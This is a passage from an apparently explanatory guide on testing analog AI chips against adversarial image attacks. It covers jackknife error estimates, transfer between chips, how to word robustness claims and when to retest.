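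The table has 12 cells off the diagonal but only four chips, and one odd chip affects six of those cells. Treating the cells as independent would give a standard error of 3.8 points. Mamede and colleagues avoid this mistake with a jackknife, which removes each model in turn, both as a source and as a target, and recalculates the average. For $K$ chips,

$$\text{standard error}=\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(m_{(k)}-\bar m\right)^2}$$

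where $m_{(k)}$ is the average without chip $k$ and $\bar m$ is the mean of these averages. Leaving out chips 1 to 4 in turn gives 37.7%, 38.3%, 39.2% and 29.8%. The standard error is 6.5 points, and most of it comes from chip 4.

An attacker may also buy several chips. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studied the same problem in software, where a seller gives each buyer a slightly different copy of a classifier. On traffic signs, images made to fool one copy also fooled a second copy 6.5% of the time when the copies were trained separately. A method that adds a different misleading signal to each copy cut this rate to 0.5%. These rates may be low partly because the attack looks for the smallest change that fools the first copy.

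Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023) found in *Adaptive Attractors* that the protection weakened when buyers worked together, with the attack success rate rising steadily as they combined more copies. With a redesigned defence, the rate levelled off at about 15%, even with forty copies. Nobody has shown whether the success rate against retrained chips would keep rising or level off. To find out, a tester with eight chips could make images that fool one, two, four and then seven of them at once, and try each set on a chip left out of the attack.

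### Wording the claims

"The chip is 62% robust to white-box attacks" would be a bad summary of the VGG-8 results, because it omits who the attacker was, how large the changes were and which chip the attacker worked on. A good claim is specific enough for another tester to disprove. With imaginary figures, and the transfer table above, the five rows might support these statements:

| What the attacker has | Claim |
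|---|---|
| Original model | PGD and Carlini–Wagner images made on the original model, with changes up to 4/255, left four chips with 74% accuracy on average (range 69–78%). |
| Retrained digital model | Images made with a chip's exact weights, but without its analog errors, left that chip with 66% accuracy at the same limit. |
| Sibling chip | Images made on one chip fooled another from the same batch 36% of the time on average, and 60% for the worst pair. |
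| Target chip, queries only | With 5,000 label queries per image, the attack fooled the chip on 80% of images. Larger budgets are untested. |
| Target chip, internal signals | The attack fooled the chip on 98% of images. The maker claims no robustness against this attacker. |

The report should also give the test date, the time since programming and the accuracy without an attack. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a figure such as 90% accuracy under changes of up to 4/255 leaves out the inputs that are easiest to attack. For a person detector, the remaining 10% might be mostly people in dark clothes. The tester should therefore examine the images that fail and list those that fail at the smallest change.

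*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also recommends publishing the code and the trained model so that others can check the result. A maker can't publish a chip, but it can publish the attack images and the chip's recorded outputs. Publishing a chip's retrained weights would help someone attack that chip, so the published weights should come from a chip that the maker won't sell.

### When chips or time are short

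With one chip and a day or two, the most useful tests are these:

1. Run the unaltered images on the chip, several times if it is noisy.
2. Make PGD images on the original model and on the retrained digital model, at two or three limits, and run both sets on the chip. This takes only a few thousand runs.
3. Attack the chip itself on 100 images. Use PGD with the chip in the loop if the internal signals are available, and also try a search that uses only labels.

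A hundred images give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is too wide to compare two designs but narrow enough to distinguish 5% accuracy from 60%. Without a second chip, the tester should mark the sibling row "not tested". If one becomes available, the tester can run the finished attack images on it within minutes. The tester can then attack the second chip and run the resulting images on the first.

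Tests of digital devices need fewer units. If two microcontrollers give identical outputs on a few thousand images, one can represent all units running the same software.

### When to test again

| What has changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| The maker reprograms or retrains the chip | Make new images for every row that uses the chip or its weights |
| The chip drifts | Repeat the chip tests on a schedule |
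| A new batch arrives | Test a fresh random sample of chips |
| The original weights become public | Fill in the original-model row if it is empty, and revise the claim about who can carry out this attack |
| Someone publishes a stronger attack | Add it to every row where the attacker could use it |

Tests for drift should be frequent at first and less frequent later. In the simulation by Lammie and colleagues, the chip lost more accuracy in the first day than in the next six days. They note that the effects of drift grow roughly with the logarithm of time, so it might be sensible to test the chip one day, ten days, 100 days and about three years after programming.

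Showing whether the chip has become more robust requires new adversarial images made on the chip as it is now. If the old images do more damage than before when they are rerun, the chip has become easier to fool and the old claim no longer holds, but if they do less, the chip may still be just as vulnerable to new images.
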